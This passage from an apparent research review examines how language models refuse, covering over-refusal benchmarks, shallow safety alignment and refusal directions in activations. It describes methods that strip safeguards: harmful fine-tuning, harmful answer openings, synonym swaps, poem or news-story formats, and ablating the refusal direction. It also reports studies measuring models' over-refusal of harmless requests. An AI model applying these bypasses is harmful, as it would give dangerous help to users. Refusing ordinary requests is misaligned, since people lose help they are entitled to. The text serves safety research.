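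They labelled the answers by hand. Llama-2-70b-chat, running with Meta's original standing instructions (the "system prompt"), fully refused 99.5% of the unsafe requests, and GPT-4 refused 97.5%. On a test of harmful requests alone, the two models would look almost the same. But Llama-2 fully refused 38% of the safe requests, against 6.4% for GPT-4. Llama-2 partly refused another 21.6% of the safe requests, for instance by declining to promote harmful activities before suggesting ways to kill time at an airport.

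Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to particular words and phrases. They suggest that words like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe requests in Llama-2's safety training data, but they could not check this because Meta had not published the data. They also warn that XSTest can reveal specific weaknesses in a model but cannot establish that it is strong in general.

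Newer models soon answered nearly all of XSTest's safe requests, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of such requests in *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, write harmful requests and turn each into five that should be safe but still provoke refusals. For example, "how to kill a person" could become a request to describe making a realistic-looking prop knife for a play. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. This produced 80,000 requests, including a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models refused. The benchmark also has 600 toxic requests, to catch models that answer everything.

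Models that refused more toxic requests also tended to refuse more of the hard safe ones (rank correlation 0.89 across 32 models). This is consistent with the strictness factor that later benchmark comparisons found. But some of the "safe" requests may be harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% get past the vote when a tenth of the candidates are toxic. The share is probably higher in the hard set, because choosing requests that models refuse tends to include those they were right to refuse.

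### Training on the refusal or on the reason for it

Most answers in safety-training data contain a stock refusal followed by an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested which part causes over-refusal. They fine-tuned base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, on versions of a dataset with 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. The versions differed only in the answers to the harmful requests, which contained the stock refusal, the explanation or both.

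They then measured compliance, the share of requests that a judge counted as answered. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, while OKTest, like the safe half of XSTest, contains harmless lookalikes. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Safety answers used in training | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest, safe | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
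| Stock refusal, then rationale | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Stock refusal within rationale | 3% | 3% | 58% | 52% |
| Rationale, then stock refusal | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Rationale only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Rationale naming the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |
| Rationale in generic terms | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |

Removing the stock refusal raised compliance on XSTest's safe requests from 39% to 71%, while compliance on AdvBench's harmful requests stayed at 2%. The model explained how to blow up a balloon, but when asked how to blow up a house, it still gave no instructions and warned that this was illegal and dangerous.

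Moving the stock refusal from the beginning to the end of the answer raised XSTest compliance to 60%. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Think Before Refusal*, where they trained 15 base models to reflect on a dangerous request before giving a standard refusal. With reflections written by GPT-4, Llama-2-70B's compliance with XSTest's safe requests rose from 64% to 96%, and its compliance with the unsafe ones stayed at 0%.

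Kim and Kim ruled out several simpler explanations for the gap between models trained on rationales and models trained on stock refusals. Rationales are longer than stock refusals, but training on only the first sentence of each rationale worked about as well as training on the whole rationale. Telling the models to think step by step at test time did not close the gap, and neither did using more safety data. With 2,048 safety examples, Llama answered 70% of XSTest's safe requests when trained on rationales but only 16% when trained on stock refusals alone. The gap also appeared in models with 70 billion parameters or more.

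The apology seems to be only part of the cause. When every rationale began with "Thank you for asking!", Llama's compliance on XSTest fell from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase is not a refusal. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, this version thanked the user, warned that plumbing can be dangerous and recommended a plumber. Any fixed opening may become a learned response to alarming words. Using 15 different refusal phrases instead of one raised Llama's compliance to 55%, still well below the 71% without any refusal phrases. For Mistral-7B, the same change also raised compliance with the harmful requests in AdvBench from 1% to 10%.

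In a further experiment, Kim and Kim restored the stock refusal to the rationale-only answers only where the request contained one chosen word, which changed about 51 of the 256 answers. They did this separately for "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", then tested each version on 50 harmless requests per word. Restoring the refusal for "shoot" lowered Llama's compliance with harmless "shoot" requests from 88% to 72%. Compliance with harmless requests containing the chosen word fell for all five words in all four models tested.

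Some of the drops in compliance were less specific to the word than this suggests. Llama's compliance on harmless "money" requests fell from 60% to 36% when the refusal accompanied "money", but it also fell to 42% when the refusal accompanied any of the other four words. So only six of the 24 percentage points, or three requests out of 50, are specific to "money".

The researchers also blanked out parts of each request to see which ones most affected the model's uncertainty about its first word. The most influential part was a risky word in 61% of 79 safe XSTest requests after training with the stock refusal, and in none after training on rationales alone.

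### Better discrimination or less willingness to refuse

The extra answers to harmless requests could come from better discernment or merely from lower strictness. Psychologists separate these possibilities with signal detection theory, which they also use to distinguish how well people hear a faint tone from how readily they report one. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. Then

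$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes 2.05. A higher $d'$ means that refusals distinguish better between the two kinds of request. The criterion $c$ describes willingness to refuse, and a lower value means readier refusal.

Kim and Kim do not report $d'$, but it can be calculated from their compliance rates. On AdvBench and XSTest, Llama trained with the stock refusal and the rationale refuses 98% of harmful requests ($H = 0.98$) and 61% of harmless ones ($F = 0.61$), so $d' = 2.05 - 0.28 = 1.77$. Llama trained on rationales alone has the same $H$ but $F = 0.29$, so $d' = 2.05 + 0.55 = 2.61$. The criterion also rises, from −1.17 to −0.75. If the model had only become less willing to refuse, with $d'$ still at 1.77, cutting false refusals to 29% would have reduced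 refusals of harmful requests to about 89%, but they stayed at 98%.

The same calculation for the other models and for the second pair of test sets gives a less uniform picture.

| $d'$ | AdvBench and XSTest, both parts | AdvBench and XSTest, rationale only | MaliciousInstruct and OKTest, both parts | MaliciousInstruct and OKTest, rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.77 | 2.61 | 1.83 | 1.81 |
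| Mistral-7B | 2.30 | 2.43 | 2.70 | 2.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.18 | over 3.0 | 1.91 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.72 | 2.27 | 2.18 | 2.59 |

Discrimination improves in six of the eight comparisons. Both exceptions are on the second pair of sets, where it does not improve for Llama and gets worse for Mistral. Llama's compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6%, which is only four more answers because the set has 100 requests. When refusal is near 100%, a few answers can change $d'$ a lot, and these four cancelled a gain of about 0.5. With 1,024 safety examples instead of 256, Llama's $d'$ on this pair is 1.70 with the stock refusal and 2.68 without it, but Mistral's still falls from 2.01 to 1.84 without it.

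One value in the table needed a correction, because Mistral refused every MaliciousInstruct request and $z(1)$ is infinite. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) gives the usual correction of adding 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests.

All these values depend on the assumption that a model's tendency to refuse follows two normal curves of equal width, one for harmful and one for harmless requests. They also depend on the assumption that the two sets differ only in harm, which is false because AdvBench consists mostly of commands and XSTest mostly of questions. In *Mood Matters* (2026), commands and statements had the highest refusal rates of the sentence forms tested, both for harmful requests (100% and 98%) and for harmless ones (25% and 30%). The $d'$ of a single model may therefore partly reflect grammar. The comparison between two versions of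 Llama is more reliable because both received the same requests, though they could still differ in how they respond to grammar.

The scoring rules are a more serious problem. Kim and Kim told the judge to count an answer to a harmful request as compliance if it made any attempt to help, even after a refusal. An answer to a harmless request counted as a refusal if it included any refusal, disclaimer or ethical caution, even if full help followed. A model that apologises and then explains how to shoot a goal in football would therefore count as refusing. Training with stock refusals presumably makes such answers more common, so part of the gap between 39% and 71% may be due to refusal style.

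The scoring rule is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Under the more lenient rule, the rationale-only model's compliance on XSTest was 81%. For the model trained with stock refusals to match that, about 69% of its responses counted as refusals would have to be real help with an apology or warning attached. The paper does not report that model's score under the lenient rule, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

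Instructions seem to affect discrimination less than training does. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models system prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly or refusing unsafe requests. The average criterion ranged from 0.55 with prompts to answer down to 0.30 with prompts to refuse, while the average $d'$ stayed between 2.25 and 2.46. The criterion shifted in the same direction in all 13 models. Three of the models answered at most 30 requests each, so their individual values are rough.

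The XSTest results fit this pattern. If we count only full refusals, removing Meta's system prompt moved Llama-2's criterion from −1.14 to −0.44 but barely changed its $d'$, from 2.88 to 3.04.

A similar calculation is useful after fine-tuning, but $d'$ does not measure safety. Suppose a parent model refuses 98% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, and the fine-tuned checkpoint refuses 88% and 15%. $d'$ falls only from 2.31 to 2.21, so the checkpoint distinguishes the two kinds of request almost as well as the parent, but it answers six times as many harmful requests (12% rather than 2%).

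### The effect of a single word

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added one unrelated alarming word to the end of each of 130 requests that eight models, with up to 27 billion parameters, had all answered. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. That increase overstates the effect of sounding harmful alone, because an added word can change what the user seems to want. In a related test on harmless requests, nearly all the refusals treated the added word as part of the request.

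Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They took harmless OR-Bench requests that a model had refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across the eight models. Replacing an unimportant word in the same requests changed refusals by at most two points. Only language models, not people, checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning.

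The same method also reduced refusals of harmful requests, by 8 to 23 points. But the harmfulness of the answers, as scored by a classifier, rose by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of the new answers may have been safe, or the classifier may have missed some of the harm. Either way, the fall in refusals was a poor guide to the rise in measured harm. For about a quarter of the toxic requests, including some about bombs or self-harm, the researchers could not find a harmless-sounding word with the same meaning.

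People are not very good at guessing which words will affect refusals. Words the researchers expected to reassure a model, such as ones suggesting an educational or professional purpose, did not reduce refusals, while words for a literary style did. The ranking of words also differed between models, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 between the ranking for Qwen3.5-4B and those for the other seven. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend controlling the vocabulary of safety tests.

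A parent model and its fine-tuned checkpoint normally receive the same requests, so the wording of those requests alone cannot make their scores differ. But if fine-tuning makes a model less likely to refuse because of a word such as "hack", the measured fall in refusals will depend on how often "hack" appears in the test. Two benchmarks could then give different estimates of how much safety the same training run removed.

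### Obvious harm and disguised harm

Two studies seem to disagree about how much refusal depends on a request's wording. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that refusal depended mainly on whether a request was harmful and less on trigger words. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that refusals of harmful requests fell sharply once they removed the alarming language.

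Both findings could be true, because a request with no listed trigger word can still ask openly for something dangerous. Golchin and Wetter removed a wider range of cues and moved some requests into settings such as a game world. This left fewer signs of the user's purpose and may have changed what some of the requests asked for.

Ceiling effects could explain some of the remaining disagreement. Kwon's main model refused every harmful request with or without trigger words, so the words could not raise the rate. In a model that refused less often, they changed the rate by seven points. The harmless requests with and without trigger words also came from different collections, which makes the effect of the words on over-refusal hard to isolate.

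The two results are consistent if models mostly refuse when they can recognise harm from the request, and alarming words are part of how they recognise it. Some reliance on those words is reasonable, since someone who asks about killing is more likely to mean harm than someone who asks about gardening. It is a fault when one word outweighs the rest of the sentence, as with the Python process. *Mood Matters* found some evidence that models also use the meaning of a request. Suppressing the model's internal signal for sentence form led it to comply with harmful requests in only 8% of cases.

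A model that answers a well-disguised harmful request may have failed to recognise the harm, even if it would refuse harm it did recognise. The user gets dangerous help whether the model missed the harm or recognised it and answered anyway, but the difference matters when diagnosing what fine-tuning has done. An evaluator could test the parent model and the fine-tuned checkpoint on harmful and harmless requests from the same source, each written once in alarming language and once in plain language. If the checkpoint refuses less often than the parent only on harmless requests in alarming language, fine-tuning has removed a false trigger for refusal. If it also refuses openly harmful requests less often in both wordings, a weaker reaction to certain words can't be the whole explanation.

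## Does safety training change more than the form of answers?

In 2023, several researchers suspected that turning a base model into an assistant mainly changes the form of its answers. If that is also true of safety training, a lower refusal rate after fine-tuning might reflect only a change in form.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. In 43% of comparisons, people rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better. To explain this, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, the first stage of training, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already imitate forum arguments, textbooks and advice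 columns, and later training only selects the style of a helpful assistant.

Their evidence on safety was thinner. Only 13 of the training examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive requests, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the malice was implicit.

### How many words change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing a chat model with its base model token by token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a language model writes by repeatedly giving every possible next token a probability and choosing one. Lin and colleagues had the chat model answer 1,000 instructions. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the same instruction and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked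 the token the chat model had chosen.

Llama-2's base model ranked the chat model's chosen token first 77.7% of the time. In each of three pairs of base and aligned models, only 5% to 7% of the aligned model's tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Many of these were words that organise an answer, such as "However" and "Here", or words that refuse, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The base and aligned models' predictions also became more alike as the answer went on. Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment mostly teaches the language style of an assistant.

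These percentages can understate how much training changes the answers. The base model predicts each token from what the chat model has already written, so after "I'm sorry, but I" it will predict more of a refusal. A single token can also determine the rest of the answer. If training changes "Sure" to "Sorry" at the start of a 300-token answer, and the base model would predict every token after that, the measured change is 0.3%, even though the user gets a refusal instead of instructions.

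Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested how much of alignment a small change could reproduce. They trained two Llama-2 base models to imitate the chat models by adjusting only the final layer, which converts a model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. On harmful requests from AdvBench, the attack success rate of the smaller model fell from 66% to 0%, the same as the chat model's. Its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, well short of the chat model's 23.0%.

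Chen and colleagues call what the final layer learned "superficial knowledge" because the change affects only the choice of tokens. That name is debatable for safety, because the frozen layers must already have carried information that separates AdvBench's requests from mathematics problems. Otherwise, the new final layer could not have learned to treat them differently. That information might have been about harm or only about alarming words, and none of the paper's four tests measured over-refusal.

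The same experiments show that training a model to sound like an assistant does not by itself make it safe. Fine-tuning the smaller base model on the LIMA examples raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 66% to 84%.

### Why refusals depend on the opening words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) applied the token-by-token comparison to safety. They took the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 study, also led by Xiangyu Qi, that made fine-tuning a safety concern, and paired each with a harmful answer. At each position in the answer, they gave the safety-trained model and its base model the instruction and the answer so far, then measured how much the models' next-token predictions differed.

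Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P(w)$ is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token $w$, and $Q(w)$ is the base model's, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Suppose, to simplify, that each model can only refuse or comply. If the safety-trained model refuses with probability 0.96 and the base model with probability 0.20, the divergence is about 1.39. If those probabilities are 0.10 and 0.08 later in the answer, the divergence there is about 0.003.

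For both Llama and Gemma, the safety-trained model diverged from its base model much more over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

The opening of an answer also strongly affected the rest of it. Llama-2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. Forcing its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rate to 2.1%, and doing the same with Gemma's base model lowered it from 85.4% to 1.0%. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful, so the lower rates don't just reflect the added apology. In these models, answers that began with an apology usually withheld the harmful help, which supports using refusal phrases as a sign of safety, at least when nothing interferes with the rest of the answer.

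Safety training is shallow partly because of its data. People who write example refusals begin by refusing, and hardly anyone would write an answer that starts giving dangerous instructions and then stops. Training on human feedback has the same gap because it rewards or penalises answers that the model writes itself, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the harmful beginnings it could learn to recover from.

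Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation that would apply even if every refusal in the training set were complete and well written. They use "autoregressive consistency" to mean a model's tendency to continue in the direction its answer has already taken. Standard fine-tuning raises the score of each correct next token by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. A base model may give the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, so $1-p$ is 0.95. After "I cannot fulfil your", it may give the next word a probability of 0.90, so $1-p$ is only 0.10. Training therefore changes the opening most and barely alters how the model continues.

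Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for two common training methods, but the proof assumes that the base model assigns a probability close to 1 to each later token and that the training steps are limited in size and number. In the two Llama models they measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but settled at around 0.5. The proof therefore describes a tendency well but doesn't establish that safety training must be shallow.

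The same mechanism helps explain why fine-tuning can remove refusals so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the largest changes came in the first few tokens of its responses. Six parameter updates raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

They then fine-tuned the model with a penalty for changing its predictions, which was much stronger for the first five tokens than for later ones. After fine-tuning on a harmless collection of dialogue summaries, the ASR was 3.2% with the penalty and 23.4% without it, and the model still learned to summarise almost as well. When the model was fine-tuned on the harmful examples, the penalty reduced the ASR from 88.9% to 4.6%. Gemma barely needed the penalty for harmless data, since its ASR started at 1.8% and was still below 3% after ordinary fine-tuning on any of the three harmless datasets.

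### What deeper training changed

To make refusals deeper, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 additional safety examples. Half the time, a refusal directly followed the harmful request. Otherwise, up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer came first, so the model had to learn to refuse after starting to comply. To keep its other behaviour the same, they also included ordinary instructions paired with answers the model had given before this training.

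After this training, the model differed much more from the base model in the later part of harmful answers than it had before. The attack success rate (ASR) on answers that already began harmfully fell from between 42% and 57%, depending on the length of the beginning, to between 3% and 5%. The model also became more resistant to two other kinds of attack, and its ordinary answers were nearly as good as before. It lost less of its safety than the original model did when fine-tuned on harmless data, but it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

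Developers therefore partly choose how deep safety training goes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) supports this with a different method, introducing safety training in stages. The paper reports that, averaged over three models, this method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer.

### Shallow and stylistic are different claims

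Shallow alignment does not prove that refusals are only a matter of style, though people often treat it as proof. "Shallow" describes where in the answer a behaviour is produced, while "stylistic" describes what the behaviour responds to. For example, a guard who checks every visitor's identity card at the front door but never patrols the building provides shallow security, yet he is still checking who the visitors are. If he instead admitted anyone in a suit, he would be responding to style, and this would be true wherever in the building he stood.

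| | Responds to the harm in a request | Responds to its wording or format |
|---|---|---|
| Affects only the opening | Refuses a dangerous request in any wording, but doesn't stop once a harmful answer has begun | Refuses at the word "kill", but doesn't stop once a harmful answer has begun |
| Affects the whole answer | Breaks off whenever the content becomes dangerous | Breaks off at an alarming word, even in a harmless answer |

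Shallow safety training does not by itself make the refusal rate an invalid measurement. For a model in the top left cell, if users send plain requests and the model writes its answers from the beginning, each refusal withholds real help, and the refusal rate correctly measures how often that happens.

If refusal is shallow, meaning that it depends mostly on how the response opens, the refusal rate will probably generalise badly. Anything that makes a refusal opening less likely, such as an unfamiliar format or a few hours of fine-tuning, can lead the model to comply, because little else stops it. Shallow refusal is therefore at best a sign of a fragile safe disposition, even if the model refuses exactly the right requests.

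One experiment shows that a change in the form of a model's answers can still depend on whether the request is harmful. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) fine-tuned base models on answers without the instructions that had prompted them. Some of the training sets included refusals that explained which safety rule the request had broken. The models could learn from these what a refusal looks like, but never saw one paired with a harmful request.

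One version of Gemma-2-9B was trained on 1,000 answers from the Dolly collection, none of them refusals. It refused 13% of XSTest's unsafe requests and 11% of the safe requests that resemble them. With 500 refusals added to the training data, it refused 76% of the unsafe requests and only 18% of the safe ones, raising the signal detection measure $d'$ from about 0.1 to 1.6. The judge counted an apology followed by help as compliance, so the model's additional refusals were not just apologies.

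After training, the model's refusals mostly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so much of its knowledge of when to refuse must have come from pretraining. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well, since training provided a form of answer and the base model already knew when to use it. The explanations in the training refusals did give the model some clues, because a refusal that mentions weapons partly reveals what the request was about.

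After learning from the form alone, this version of Gemma refused only 30% of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct, compared with 98% for a version trained on complete pairs of requests and refusals. A smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, refused an average of 45% of harmful requests across four benchmarks after training on Alpaca answers and 500 refusals, compared with 90% after training on complete pairs. An and colleagues found that the gap generally narrowed in larger models.

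### Harmful requests in a familiar format

If refusals depended only on harm, asking for a list or a poem should make little difference. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested this on 36 models with 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks. They used GPT-4o to reduce each request to its central phrase, so that "Create a list of chemical warfare agents" became "chemical warfare agents". In 32 models, the attack success rate was higher for the original requests than for the shortened ones. Mistral models showed the largest differences, while Llama and Gemma models showed small or negative ones.

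Shortening a request can change its meaning as well as its style. "Chemical warfare agents" might be a request for a definition, and a judge would be right to rate a short encyclopedia entry as harmless. In a more controlled test, Xiao and colleagues also added six formats to 50 harmful phrases. Asking for a list raised the average attack success rate by only 1.5 percentage points, while news stories raised it by 13.4 points and Shakespearean English by 28.7. The legal format raised the average by 5.1 points but increased the rate in only 16 of the 36 models. Format clearly matters, but for some formats and models it matters much less than the figure of 32 out of 36 might suggest.

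Their fine-tuning experiment is more informative, because the researchers controlled what the model learned. They rewrote 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions as requests for lists or for poems, and also made a version with no style phrase. After fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one version at a time, they tested it on the harmful requests in every format. The attack success rate rose almost everywhere, but most sharply when the harmful requests had the same format as the harmless training data. Mixing in instructions without a style phrase reduced the effect.

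After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on lists, harmful requests for lists had a much higher attack success rate (ASR), even when they were worded differently from the training requests. Sharing only the word "create" with the training requests had a much smaller effect. The model had therefore not simply memorised a phrase. It seems to have learned to carry out requests for lists, which made it less likely to refuse harmful ones.

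The judge in this experiment assessed whether answers were harmful, so the model was giving more harmful help, not just apologising less. There were similar increases on two other safety scorers in a larger version of the experiment. A fall in refusals here would have been a true warning, but only if the evaluator had tested the right format. In one comparison, fine-tuning on news stories raised ASR by only 0.8 points on the original requests but by 34.2 points on requests for news stories. An evaluator who used only the usual benchmark could easily have concluded that fine-tuning had left that model's safety intact.

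### Repairing one format or restoring a disposition

The larger version used 10,000 harmless examples in each of six formats. Xiao and colleagues compared several ways to protect the model. They added 50 ordinary safety examples, in which the model refuses a harmful request, or the same 50 examples rewritten in the format of the rest of the training data. They also tried the penalty that Qi and colleagues had used to keep a model's opening tokens close to the original. The table gives the change in ASR, in percentage points, when they tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the format it had trained on.

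| Training format | No protection | 50 ordinary safety examples | 50 examples in the same format | Opening tokens held close to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 | +0.5 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 | +0.6 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 | −1.0 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 | −6.5 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 | +0.2 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 | +0.2 |

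Ordinary safety examples removed more than half of the rise for poems and about five-sixths of it for legal documents. They should have done little for either if safety training only taught the model to refuse in the formats it had practised. Some of what the model learned from one kind of request therefore carried over to another, but not all of it, and examples in the matching format did better in every row.

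Those matched examples might restore a general tendency to avoid harm, or they might only improve safety in the format they match. Results from other formats suggest that matching adds little beyond that format. After fine-tuning on news stories, the average ASR across all six formats fell by 1.6 points with matched examples and by 1.0 with ordinary ones. After fine-tuning on legal documents, it fell by 1.5 and 0.9 points. These averages include the format used in training, where matched examples lowered ASR by 13 points more than ordinary ones for news and 18 points more for legal documents. That advantage in one format should add at least two points to the difference between the six-format averages, but the difference was only 0.6 points in both cases. If both sets of results describe the same trained models, matching gave no average advantage across the other five formats, and ordinary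 examples may have done slightly better there.

Adding 50 matched examples is still a sensible precaution for a company that knows what format its customers will use. But a good score in that format is weaker evidence of a safe disposition than a good score in formats that appeared in neither the fine-tuning data nor the safety examples.

The last column connects these results to shallow alignment. In Llama, a penalty that held the opening tokens steady prevented nearly all the damage, so learning a new format seems to have weakened refusals mainly by changing how the answers began. The penalty was less dependable in Gemma-3-12B, whose ASR rose by 26.7 points with it and 16.0 points without it after the model learned Shakespearean English.

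### How far the hypothesis goes

The superficial alignment hypothesis is hard to test as a whole because its terms are vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that its supporters rely on three kinds of evidence: that a model can adapt with few training examples, with changes to few parameters, or with only a good prompt. These findings may not reflect the same property, and none shows what triggers a refusal.

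Outside safety, there is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach more than form. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned models on increasing numbers of examples. In mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. Llama-3-8B solved 46.5% of the test problems after training on 1,000 mathematics examples, compared with 14.7% after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples. But GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers to the mathematics problems 84.4% of the time, so relying only on its comparisons would have meant choosing the model that was worse at mathematics.

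Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They did not test safety, and learning to refuse may need less new ability than learning to solve problems. But recognising disguised harm can take several steps of reasoning. More training might improve that ability long after the model has learned to say "I can't help with that", and a test made up of obviously harmful requests would not show the improvement.

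Lyu and colleagues dispute the idea that deeper refusals would solve the problem. They predict that a model will tend to continue harmful text wherever it appears, even if the answer began with a proper refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from harmful openings, much as Qi and colleagues had. The attack success rate was then between 4% and 21% when the harmful text came at the beginning, depending on the text's length, but between 18% and 34% when it came later. Training with harmful text at varied positions reduced the rate for later text to between 3% and 6%. As with the matched formats, each remedy worked best, or nearly so, on cases like those in its training data. A model that fails to stop may still recognise the harm, since *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal of harm becomes clearer further into a harmful answer.

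All these findings come from a fairly narrow set of models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, discusses the claim that safety training changes a model's output without fully changing what it represents internally. It treats the claim as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions, not a settled explanation. The main experiments on shallow alignment used Llama-2 and early Gemma models, whose refusals nearly always began with the same few words. Newer models word their refusals in more varied ways, and many write out their reasoning before they answer, so whether the model refuses may be determined long before the first words a user sees.

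Xiao and colleagues tested one such reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama that learned from DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning it on news stories and legal documents raised ASR in those formats by 6.3 and 1.3 points, far less than the 34.2 and 56.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Reasoning before answering may have protected it, but a model that already answered many harmful requests would have had less room to get worse.

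## What remains inside a model that has stopped refusing?

A fine-tuned model that answers a bomb-making request its parent refused may no longer detect that the request is dangerous, or it may still detect the danger and answer anyway. The answer looks the same in both cases. But when developers publish a model's parameters, researchers can record its internal activity as it reads a request, and several groups have done this to look for the difference.

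### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model passes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). After each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, its activations, which the next layer uses as input. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for harmful requests lie mostly to one side of the points for harmless ones, the line from the harmless average to the harmful average gives a "direction" for harm.

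A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to test what information they carry. From a list of activations $h$ it computes a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

and labels the request harmful if $s$ is above zero. Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to labelled examples and leave the model unchanged. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it for anything.

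AUROC, the usual measure of a probe, is the same AUC used in the benchmark comparisons. Here it is the chance that a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a probe labels requests harmful if they score above zero, and that three harmless requests score −3, −2 and −1 while three harmful ones score 1, 2 and 3. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 4, the order is unchanged and AUROC is still 1, but the probe now labels all six requests harmless because every score is below zero.

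### One direction for refusal, then several

In 2024, researchers reported that a single direction largely governed refusal in the chat models they tested. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, describe the method. It takes the average activations on requests the model should refuse and subtracts the average on harmless ones. If $r$ is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, then

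$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r \qquad\text{and}\qquad h' = h + \alpha r$$

remove it and add it. Removing it makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding enough of it makes the model refuse harmless ones too. Wan and colleagues used an intervention of this kind when they compared scorers.

Later work complicated this result. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model tested had a "cone" of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model can't do, and found that many were quite different. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

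Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, so the directions seem to control how readily the model refuses more than how well it tells the two apart. The directions differed mainly in the form of refusal they produced, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details. The activations therefore reflect both how readily the model refuses and how it words the refusal, neither of which is the same as a signal of harm.

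### Separating harm from refusal

A model usually refuses harmful requests, so a direction computed from its activations on them could represent either harm or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by studying the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless ones it refused. They checked whether the activations on these requests resembled those for correctly refused harmful requests or correctly accepted harmless ones.

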